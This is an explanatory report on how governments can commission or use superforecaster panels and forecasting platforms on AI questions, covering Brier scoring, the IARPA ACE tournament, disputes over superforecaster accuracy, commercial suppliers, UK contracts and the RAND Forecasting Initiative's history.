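# Government use of superforecaster panels and forecasting platforms on AI questions

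## What forecasting panels are

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) need an estimate of how fast the technology will advance, and many of the best-informed people work for the companies building it. Leaders of several of those companies say that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, is only a few years away. They see unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but they also have investors to persuade. An official who must decide this year whether to set up a regulator or buy computing capacity therefore wants a second opinion, preferably a numerical one, because verbal forecasts can be vague. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context, so whoever says it can hardly turn out wrong.

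A forecasting panel is a recruited, usually paid group that answers a set list of questions with probabilities. Some panels consist of subject experts. Others consist of superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts over many scored questions (the company Good Judgment Inc, which sells their forecasts, also uses the word as a trademark). A forecasting platform is a website where many people enter probabilities, which the operator combines and later scores. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are public examples. Customers of either a panel or a platform normally receive an aggregate, the single probability or distribution computed from many people's forecasts.

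There are two common ways to get a probability from a group of people. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, give the example of a contract worth $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them. Polls are easier to run, with little loss of accuracy. In the experiment reported in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, traders had to state their own probability before each trade. Those stated probabilities, properly combined, predicted events at least as well as the market's prices did. Combining them with prices worked better than using prices alone, so the prices evidently left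 out some of what the traders knew.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for forecasts that add no information. Many research papers add the squared differences for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so a buyer comparing two track records needs to know which scale each one uses.

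The score is suitable for paying or ranking people because forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. On events that happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16, and one who exaggerates to 95% will average about 0.18. The first term depends on how uncertain the events are, which the forecaster can't control, so scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note in *Judging political judgment* that a good score for forecasting the weather is much easier to earn in Phoenix than in St. Louis.

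Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. About one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10% should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability called discrimination. Suppose that ten events out of a hundred will occur. A forecaster who gives 10% to all hundred is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but hasn't helped the client work out which ten to prepare for. Another forecaster gives 50% to twenty of them, including the ten that occur, and 0% to the other eighty. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score improves to 0.05 because of better discrimination.

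Forecasters differ in both calibration and discrimination. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of Good Judgment Open on 108 questions, matching forecasts made on the same day. When the public users gave probabilities near zero (0.4% on average), the event happened 6.5% of the time. Over the whole range, their probabilities missed the actual frequencies by an average of 6.8 percentage points, against 1.4 for the superforecasters. On discrimination, superforecasters gave an average of 74% to outcomes that happened and 12% to those that did not, while the public users gave 68% and 16%. Karvetski was writing for Good Judgment. The comparison group was members of the public who had signed up to a website, so the results are not evidence about how superforecasters compare with experts. Individually, superforecasters had 36% less error than the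 public users, but the lead shrank to 25% when Karvetski aggregated each group's forecasts, which suggests that good aggregation can make up for some of an ordinary crowd's lack of skill.

### The ACE tournament

Most of the evidence for these methods goes back to Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme that ran from 2010 to 2015 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA's call for bids, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), set out a contest in which each team would recruit its own forecasters, answer the same questions as its rivals and keep a running aggregate forecast that the government could read at any time. Scores covered the whole time a question was open, so a team gained by being right early. Teams had to beat the plain average of forecasts from a separate group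 recruited by the government, by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third.

IARPA wanted about a hundred questions a year, on events from one month to a little over a year ahead. Its examples included how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide at the end of 2011, whether a given country would default on its debt and, if it did, how fast the eurozone would grow the year after. The word "contingent" in the programme's name refers to conditional forecasts like the last one. Tetlock and colleagues report that the questions teams actually received covered topics such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe.

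Five teams competed. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won easily. Over the first two years, its best algorithms gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the average of the project's control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, the project met its final-year accuracy target by the end of the first year. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year.

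The more lasting result came from experiments on the project's own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that began with 2,246 people. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts whenever they liked.

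The researchers assigned volunteers at random to training or none, and to working alone, working alone with sight of the crowd's forecasts, working in a team or trading in a market. The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for a reference class (how often do events of this kind happen?), to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. At the end of the first year the project took the top 2%, sixty people, and put them into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. Halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, the average Brier scores for the second year were as follows, on questions open for at least a month:

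| Group | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

When a question opened, untrained people working alone scored barely better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Working in teams improved accuracy throughout. Training helped at every stage in the first year, but in the second year it clearly helped only in the middle weeks. Mellers and colleagues note that the second year's "untrained" group included some people who had taken a different course the year before.

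Tetlock and colleagues estimated roughly how much each of the project's methods helped. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the project's advantage over rival programmes. Training gave an improvement of about 10% over no training, and teams or markets gave about 10% over working alone. Better statistical combination, which gave more weight to some forecasters and pushed the crowd's average away from 50%, gave 35% over a plain average. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. But the largest single gain came from how the forecasts were combined, which is worth remembering when a supplier advertises the quality of its forecasters.

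The superforecasters' own contribution is harder to isolate. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they did not fall back towards the average, as lucky winners would, in either of two successive years. This contradicted sceptics' expectations and means luck cannot be the main explanation. But people were not assigned to the elite teams at random, so the effects of talent, good colleagues and a flattering title are hard to separate. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they had not yet tested how ordinary forecasters would do with the same title.

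### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. It first circulated in November 2013, in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*, which cited an unnamed participant in the project. The column reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Eight years later, Karvetski still gave the figure as "over 30%", without explaining how it was measured.

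The study usually cited in support is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, and found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. The market opened in 2010 on the US agencies' classified network, where staff with clearances traded for points instead of money. Over its life it drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but Samotin and colleagues found that hardly any reached finished intelligence reports.

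*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review from the consultancy Arb Research (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb 2022), found that this study compared two methods as much as two groups of people. The classified forecasts came from a prediction market, apparently a thinly traded one. The project's forecasts came from a prediction poll, whose algorithm weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. Goldstein's team picked this algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. The project's own market did about as well as the classified one, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse.

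The winning poll drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Arb corrected its review after Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published a clarification, admitting that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, and suggest that it may have drawn on forecasts from the year before, but they do not know what he had seen.

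One commenter on the Arb review lists three possible explanations for the 34.7% gap, all raised by Goldstein's team: the volunteers were paid, the analysts may have trusted secret information too much, and the project had better algorithms. As the commenter notes, nobody has separated these effects, but the project's own market provides some evidence. Its traders had no secret information and presumably received the same modest pay as the other volunteers, yet they only matched the classified market. If pay or too much trust in secrets explained most of the gap, the traders should have beaten it. Aggregation is the most likely main cause, as technicalities and colleagues also think. They suspect that polling analysts and applying the same algorithm would have closed much of the gap.

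It is also doubtful whether the market represented expert opinion. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a University of Pennsylvania white paper on forecasting, pointed out in a comment on the same review that analysts chose which questions to trade on, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Over less than a year, a cleverly weighted poll of educated volunteers without access to classified information beat a classified market by about a third. That is useful to an agency choosing between a market and a poll, but it does not show that generalists beat specialists in the specialists' own field.

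A separate dispute is whether the classified market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) drew 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports and posted the questions on the market. Because reports seldom contain numbers, they asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and write down the probabilities the reports implied. The market's probabilities were, on average, 11.4 percentage points closer to the truth.

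Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market…*, objected that the readers had stated their own opinions just before interpreting the reports and could not have put them aside. Readers who forecast well also interpreted the reports well, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Mandel also scored the readers' personal forecasts, which the original paper had not compared with the market. The five readers, each working alone, averaged a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the market, a difference well within chance. The probabilities they read into the reports scored 0.252.

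Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that any two forecasts of the same events will correlate. A better test is whether a reader's interpretations track that reader's own opinions more closely than a colleague's. The correlation was 0.43 with the reader's own opinions and 0.26 with a colleague's, from which Lehner and Stastny estimate that bias explains about 12% of the variation. They added that they meant to measure how readers understand reports, regardless of what the writers had in mind. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not address the finding about the five lone readers, so the case for the market's crowd remains weak. The case against purely verbal forecasts is stronger, because experienced analysts did worse when they had to interpret a report than when they gave their own view.

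Intelligence analysts can forecast well. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports into numbers and found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. After Mandel and Barnes scored Canadian analysts in earlier work, Tetlock and Mellers noted that the Good Judgment Project's best teams had similar Brier scores over similar time frames. They warned against reading much into the similarity because nobody knew whose questions were harder.

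### From geopolitics to AI

An official asking about AI usually wants to look further ahead than ACE did. ACE's questions closed within months, and even on these the superforecasters' error was more than three times as large in a question's first week as in its last. Tetlock and Mellers recall that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research did worst on forecasts that often reached five years or more. Long horizons also remove the feedback that the tournament relied on. The project could identify its best sixty people after one year because 85 questions had closed by then. A panel asked about 2040 has to rely on its members' records on other subjects.

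Another problem is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, has no agreed threshold. By contrast, anyone can tell whether Berlusconi has left office, and Stastny and Lehner made even the vague term "lethal confrontation" usable by setting the threshold at a hundred deaths within a week. If one panel gives AGI a 30% chance by some date and another gives it 70%, they may be defining AGI differently.

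Base rates are scarce as well. Forecasters trained to begin with a reference class can count how often prime ministers lose office or governments default. The automation of scientific research has no earlier cases to count, only analogies such as electricity or the computer, and the choice of analogy largely determines the forecast. Technical knowledge may matter more here than it did in geopolitics. Technicalities and colleagues suggest turning to machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting, though with only 40% confidence.

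The Brier score is poorly suited to some AI questions. It treats a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equal errors, though Tetlock and Mellers note that forecasters whose only mistake was to miss World War III should not expect praise. It also barely distinguishes between low probabilities. If the true risk of some disaster is 5%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only 0.0016 points worse on average than one who says 5%, and it would take nearly 500 independent questions like this for that gap to reach two standard errors.

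## Choosing who makes the forecasts

Too few long-range questions about AI have resolved for a government to choose a supplier by its record on them. It has to choose by who will make the forecasts, how soon they will arrive, how much they will cost, who else pays the supplier, and whether the supplier can keep secret material secret. It also needs to know which kind of arrangement it is asking for, because "governments use our forecasts" can describe four quite different ones.

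### Commissioned, consulted, cited or sent

A government can commission a forecast, paying for the work and having a say in the questions. It can consult forecasters in briefings or meetings without buying anything. It can also cite a forecast made for another client or for the public, or receive one it didn't request. A department that commissions a forecast can ask about the decision it faces, using its own definition of AGI and its own dates, while one that cites an existing forecast has to accept the definition and dates already chosen.

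Commissioned AI forecasts are very rare in the public record, and the closest example is British. Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's website for contract notices, lists an agreement between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the research organisation Rethink Priorities for "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks". The work ran from 8 January to 28 March 2024. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition and later amended it, raising the price from £44,134 to £66,201. The notice doesn't show whether Rethink Priorities assembled a panel or gave any probabilities, so even this example may not count.

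Consultation seems to happen more often. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, has given presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and DSIT, and says it has also advised senior US national security officials. It keeps nearly all the details confidential, so outsiders can hardly check what the officials asked or what they did with the answers.

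Citing published forecasts is probably the most common of the four options, since it needs no budget or contract. Any department can quote Good Judgment's public forecasts about AGI, made for a foundation, or a public Google DeepMind paper containing forecasts from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy. Expert panels have an advantage here because their forecasts are easier to defend in an official report than those of an anonymous crowd on a website.

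The Swift Centre has also tried providing forecasts without being asked. It published five forecasts on AI, on subjects from workforce effects to autonomous weapons, and held a competition, which drew 29 entries, to turn them into four-page briefs like those political leaders receive. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, by the competition's organiser, argues that most AI policy papers are useless to an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. When the organiser wrote it, the centre was still planning to help the best authors reach decision-makers.

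### The suppliers

| Supplier | Who answers | Time to a first forecast | Privacy | Clients and funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Professional superforecasters | Days, once the questions are ready | The company's own internal platform | Businesses, foundations, defence and intelligence |
| Metaculus | The public, paid professionals or the client's staff | By agreement | Private copy of the platform, on the client's premises if wanted | Foundations, research groups, a US health agency |
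| Forecasting Research Institute | Subject experts and superforecasters | Months for a large panel | Does some private studies | Mainly foundations |
| Swift Centre | Its own forecasters, often with the client's experts | One workshop, or longer for a report | Works with clients' internal teams | Companies and non-profits, including Google DeepMind |

Good Judgment is the quickest way to get a new forecast from proven forecasters. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* puts its network at nearly 200 people. Its staff help the client word the questions, the superforecasters discuss them online, and an algorithm combines their forecasts every day. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the first answers arrive "within days", though that excludes the time needed to sign a contract and agree on the questions. A subscription to FutureFirst, which gives access to current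 forecasts and commentary on more than 70 questions, is faster still if one of those questions meets the client's need.

Good Judgment is the only one of the four with a public price for AI forecasts, and that price comes from a contract with a foundation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts, on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The reviewers gave their own probabilities for the questions Carlsmith had answered. They also forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential. The foundation seldom publishes its agreements with contractors, so this figure is an exception. The price covered the review of a long argument as well as the forecasts, so a department with five plain questions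 should expect to pay less, though it is unclear how much less.

Metaculus sells institutions a private instance, meaning a separate copy of its platform for the client's own staff. It can host the copy itself or install it on the client's premises, and it bills monthly or annually. It also runs workshops and hires out Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their accuracy on its public site, which has more than 11,000 resolved questions. Its service pages list no prices. In *Metaculus is hiring a Head of Consulting Services*, the company sought someone to lead this business who would close deals, look after clients and make a first hire within months, so a buyer with a large order has reason to ask who would do the work.

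The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is one government client of the Pro Forecasters, who forecast respiratory disease for the agency. CDC staff gave expert advice, the forecasters revised their numbers as threats such as bird flu and measles emerged, and Metaculus sent the agency a monthly report. A ministry responsible for AI could copy this arrangement with little change.

In 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, announced a project with Metaculus in which nuclear and policy specialists informed professional forecasters, who then made the predictions (*IST to Partner with Metaculus on Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*). The forecasts covered the integration of AI with nuclear weapons, tension between the United States and China, and nuclear use. Dividing the work between specialists and forecasters makes sense for AI because few people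 have both deep technical knowledge and a long record of scored forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute is more of a research group than a consultancy. It recruits the kind of experts policymakers already listen to, who seldom join forecasting websites, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. It specialises in conditional forecasts, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. It is slow; the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which its founders ran in 2022, took about four months. Foundations pay for most of its work, so a government may get a forecast for free if its question interests a funder.

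The Swift Centre works more closely with its clients than the others do. According to its *Our Services*, its analysts will make estimates jointly with a client's experts, keep the forecasts up to date and explain what a figure like 58% means. For Google DeepMind, they forecast how future AI systems would perform on a set of capability tests that the company had designed. DeepMind's staff could log in to the forecasting platform, read the analysis and ask questions during the work, according to the Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies*. This access helps catch misread questions early, but it could also let the client influence the forecasts, so a government that wants an independent view should have the forecasters record their numbers before any discussion.

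A buyer should ask where each supplier's money comes from, even though none of the four is a frontier AI company. Coefficient Giving has commissioned work from Good Judgment, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. A grant from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also supported both Metaculus (2022) and Good Judgment while their forecasters answered the same ten questions about technology, development and social progress on separate platforms. The people overlap too. One of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters co-founded Rethink Priorities, which is DSIT's contractor, and an AI policy think tank. Another used to work for Coefficient Giving. There is no sign that any funder has influenced a probability. But funders do choose which questions get asked, and two suppliers that give similar forecasts may be less independent than they look.

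Suppliers' private platforms only partly protect confidential material. They keep a question from the public, but every forecaster who works on it still reads it, and the wording alone can reveal a plan. Forecasters asked what would happen if the government banned a particular product can infer that somebody is considering a ban. Metaculus's on-premises option offers the most protection, because a department can restrict the site to its own cleared staff, much as the US agencies did with their classified prediction market. But the department then gives up the outside forecasters, who may be the reason it wanted a supplier.

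### Contracts on the public record

Web searches found no contracts about AI among UK notices naming any of the four suppliers or US awards to Good Judgment or Metaculus. These searches can miss notices that a direct query of the procurement databases would find, and they did not cover the European Union or other countries. Subcontracts and classified work may not appear in public records at all. The result is weak evidence that no such contracts exist, but good evidence that they are uncommon in Britain, where searches do find many contracts on closely related subjects.

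DSIT also buys judgment on AI from other kinds of organisation. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £49,800 contract with RAND Europe, part of the RAND research institute, for an "AGI/ASI Assessment Study" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). DSIT awarded it on 6 March 2025, and the work ran from 10 March to 30 April. In October the department paid SaferAI, a French non-profit, £63,542.92 to review how the UK's AI Security Institute assesses risk, according to Find Tender's *Justification* (2025). The larger sums go to research. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, received £720,000 to deliver the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of expert knowledge, according to Find a Tender. The AI Security Institute's contract for research and tests of AI models is worth £5 million, about 75 times as much as the 2024 forecasting contract. The supplier is again Rethink Priorities, through its UK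 company, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

British departments have also bought superforecasting, but on other subjects. DEFRA's *CSD19 Integrative Foresight and Forecasting* (2024) shows that the environment department paid ForgeFront, Good Judgment's British partner, £50,000 for seven months' work on biological threats to animals, plants and fungi. The department also wanted to test how its decision-making would respond to the forecasts. DSIT has hired ForgeFront too, to put numbers on supply chain scenarios. DSIT's contract letter, *Supply chain future scenario quantification and value setting* (2025), moved the end date from August to December 2025 at no extra cost.

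The same department has paid for studies of AGI and has hired Good Judgment's partner, but apparently never to study AGI. It had a supplier and a legal way to hire one, so a lack of either can't explain this. Price may be part of the reason. The four small contracts, three on AI and one on biological threats, cost between about £50,000 and £66,000 each, while Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment nearly three times as much as the largest of them. A department with a normal study budget should expect to buy a handful of questions or a workshop.

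### Three buyers

Suppose a minister's office has two weeks before a decision on buying computing capacity. That is too short for a new study, since even the RAND Europe contract, which started four days after the award, took seven weeks. The office should spend the first day or two collecting published forecasts and checking that their definitions fit the decision. If an important gap remains, and the department already has a contract or subscription it can use, Good Judgment may be able to fill it in time. Otherwise a workshop is the best option. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* came out of a single three-hour session. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if one built the first system of a specified advanced kind. Such estimates are imprecise. The central forecast of 34% had a 90% confidence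 interval of 11% to 61%. The results were still enough for the organisers to advise preparing for both government-led and private development, which may be all the detail a minister needs.

A regulator deciding how capable a model must be before the law requires safety tests has more time and will face more scrutiny, possibly in court. It needs forecasts of what would happen under each candidate threshold, with written reasons, from people whose expertise it can defend. The Forecasting Research Institute is the best fit, and the regulator should pay for the panel itself if it can, so that it controls the questions. Where the threshold depends on companies' confidential test results, the regulator's own staff can forecast on a private Metaculus instance while the outside panel works from public information. The regulator could also usefully give a few of the questions to a second supplier,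 as Metaculus and Good Judgment did with their ten. A wide gap between the two sets of forecasts would show that the results depend heavily on who answers.

A legislative committee preparing a hearing probably doesn't need to hire a forecasting supplier. Its evidence has to be public, and its members need to hear the disagreement as well as the average. Staff can set published forecasts side by side, each with its definition of AGI and its date. They can then send five or six of the questions to every witness, including company executives, and ask for written probabilities before the hearing. An executive who has told investors that AGI is two years away would have to give a probability for it, on the same terms as the other witnesses. If members want forecasts that are updated after the hearing, the committee could ask Metaculus to open the questions to the public. Prizes can be modest.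 In a student competition that RAND ran with Metaculus on 21 policy questions, the most accurate forecaster won $927.

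## Running a standing platform in the United States

A government that expects new questions about AI every month may want a forecasting platform that is always open, with a crowd already recruited and scored. One American platform worked this way under three owners, from 2020 until it closed in 2026. It opened as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022, and moved to RAND in 2024. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, built and ran the website.

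### Three owners

CSET designed Foretell for policymakers who want to know about the next five years, although forecasters do best over a few months. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) explains the method. Analysts first described a scenario three to seven years away, such as a new Cold War between the United States and China. They then listed predictors, which are trends that would suggest the scenario was getting closer, and chose several metrics for each. Rising tension with China, for instance, might show up in the year's trade figures or in the chance of a military conflict in the South China Sea by September. Forecasters answered questions only about the metrics, most of which they could check within 18 months.

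*Future Indices* explains how CSET used the metrics to assess the scenario. CSET compared each crowd forecast with the metric's past trend and combined the differences. Analysts still had to judge whether trade was a good sign of a Cold War, because scoring the forecasts can only show whether the crowd was right about trade.

Foretell's first scenarios concerned the AI industry and technology tensions with China, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). One question asked how many new H-1B visas, a common immigration route for AI specialists, the government would grant to the five biggest technology companies. CSET also divided the future of the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley into measurable parts, and used the crowd's forecasts to judge between experts who disagreed. CSET invested in the pilot and aimed it at policymakers in general.

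The platform gained government users when it moved to Maryland. Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, promised that US government policymakers would define the questions and use the answers in policy guidance and decisions about resources. Adam Russell was chief scientist of the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. The government funds the laboratory, but a grant from Open Philanthropy paid for INFER. INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among its users.

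INFER's staff divided the question of who would lead in AI into factors such as academic research, human capital and technological innovation (Tolchard, *How INFER enhances the connection between hard science and policy*, 2023). They also put questions about AI and misinformation to their public crowd and to attendees of the Phoenix Challenge, a Defense Department-funded seminar for senior officials and policy experts. The two groups differed strikingly on AI's immediate risks, according to INFER's *Looking back* (2023). Another set of questions, some on AI, ran at the same time on INFER and Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's platform.

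RAND took over INFER in February 2024 and relaunched it in September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The announcement (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) described Open Philanthropy's money as seed funding for INFER and named no funder for the new programme. RAND offered the service to the military, the intelligence agencies and analysts across government. Its main strategic question on AI was whether the US advantage would grow or diminish (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Artificial Intelligence*).

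### From a request to a monthly summary

Each batch of questions began with a request. Under RAND, requests came from its own researchers and the officials they supported, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains. Staff agreed on what the requester wanted to know and broke it into questions that forecasters could answer from open sources. For larger subjects, INFER had held workshops with experts from inside and outside the defence and intelligence agencies. One workshop, on semiconductor supply chains, gave analysts a list of warning signals to monitor.

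Anyone could register in about five minutes, and there were no minimum qualifications. Members entered a probability with a short written reason and were asked to return several times a month. The crowd forecast was to start as the plain average of everyone's forecasts, with more weight for accurate forecasters later. RAND still described this weighting as a future step in September 2024, which is surprising because better weighting had produced the Good Judgment Project's largest gain. Staff alone decided how each question resolved. They then calculated members' Brier scores and ranked them by how well they had done relative to the crowd.

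Volunteers could win small rewards, such as a $50 gift card for the quarter's most accurate forecaster. The platform relied more on its paid group, the Pro Forecasters. Staff chose them for accuracy and participation over the past year, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative paid them all the same monthly rate for ten hours' work. INFER had 85 Pros in 2023 and RAND had 50 in 2024. They could earn "a few hundred dollars a month", according to Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*. At $300 a month each, 50 Pros would cost $180,000 a year, not counting staff and software. That is less than Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment for a single project on AI risk.

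The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that the Pros worked on topics that mattered most to the platform's government users. It also reports that they consistently beat the rest of the crowd in 2024. RAND hired six of them to teach its analysts. Another paid role, the team lead, went to people who could recruit at least ten active forecasters and keep them involved.

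Subscribers received a monthly summary, plus an alert whenever the crowd's forecast changed notably, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative expected once or twice a month. Government users also received reports summarizing the forecasters' reasons. INFER began using language models to write these summaries in 2023 and added a heatmap showing which direction each forecast pointed on the larger strategic issue. Because officials would read the forecasters' reasons, RAND required anyone who pasted in AI-written text to say so and add their own analysis.

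### Participation and accuracy

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's closing archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons, an average of about 491 forecasts per question and 59 per forecaster. Forecasters gave written reasons about 91% of the time, which is impressive for a mostly unpaid crowd and useful to analysts who need to understand the reasoning behind a forecast.

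The average of 491 forecasts per question overstates how many a typical later question received. In 2024 the average was about 263, with 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions. A few very popular questions may have raised the overall average. A researcher could check this using the counts on the archive's pages for individual questions.

Staff scored 298 questions, or 73% of those published. Some of the other 111 were never meant to be scored, and administrators cancelled others. They gave no reason for cancelling the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score* (2025), which asked how well the Chinese company DeepSeek's best model would do on a combined measure of AI ability at the end of 2025.

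Three questions that did resolve show the range of results on AI and the chips it needs:

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would China's leading lithography company list a new machine on its website in 2022? | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| Would Japan join US restrictions on chip technology for China by 31 March 2023? | Over 90%, two months earlier | Yes | Under 0.01 |
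| Would a Chinese language model reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year of October 2024? | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The first result comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co* (2022), and Tolchard chose the second to advertise INFER's accuracy. The third, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024), concerned a public ranking in which users compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek-R1 reached third place in January 2025, after less than four months. An official who had relied on the forecast would have been poorly prepared for this event, which changed views of Chinese AI more than the other two did, though one such result doesn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated.

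Judging the crowd's forecasts fairly would require scoring every AI question against a simple rule, such as assuming that past trends continue. CSET made an early comparison of this kind on Foretell's first 16 resolved metrics and found signs that the crowd could tell when a trend was about to break. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but the archive keeps the crowd's daily forecasts on the scored questions, so a researcher could now extend the comparison to the rest.

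### China's lithography machines

The best-documented AI request under RAND concerned lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can produce fairly advanced chips. Export controls keep EUV machines and many of the better DUV machines out of China, so a Chinese-made substitute would weaken one of the main American restraints on Chinese AI.

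Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, wanted to know how China might go about making its own machines. Dang told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that the team would compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts and use the results to help propose policies for US leadership in AI.

The team asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce DUV machines able to process at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and EUV machines able to process at least 90 an hour before 2030. The EUV question excluded research machines and prototypes. Forecasting opened in October 2024 and closed at the end of November. RAND decided not to score either question because the period its stakeholders were interested in was too long for the platform.

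In early November, the crowd gave the DUV machines a 25% chance (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*, 2024). The final forecast for EUV machines was 45% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines*, 2024).

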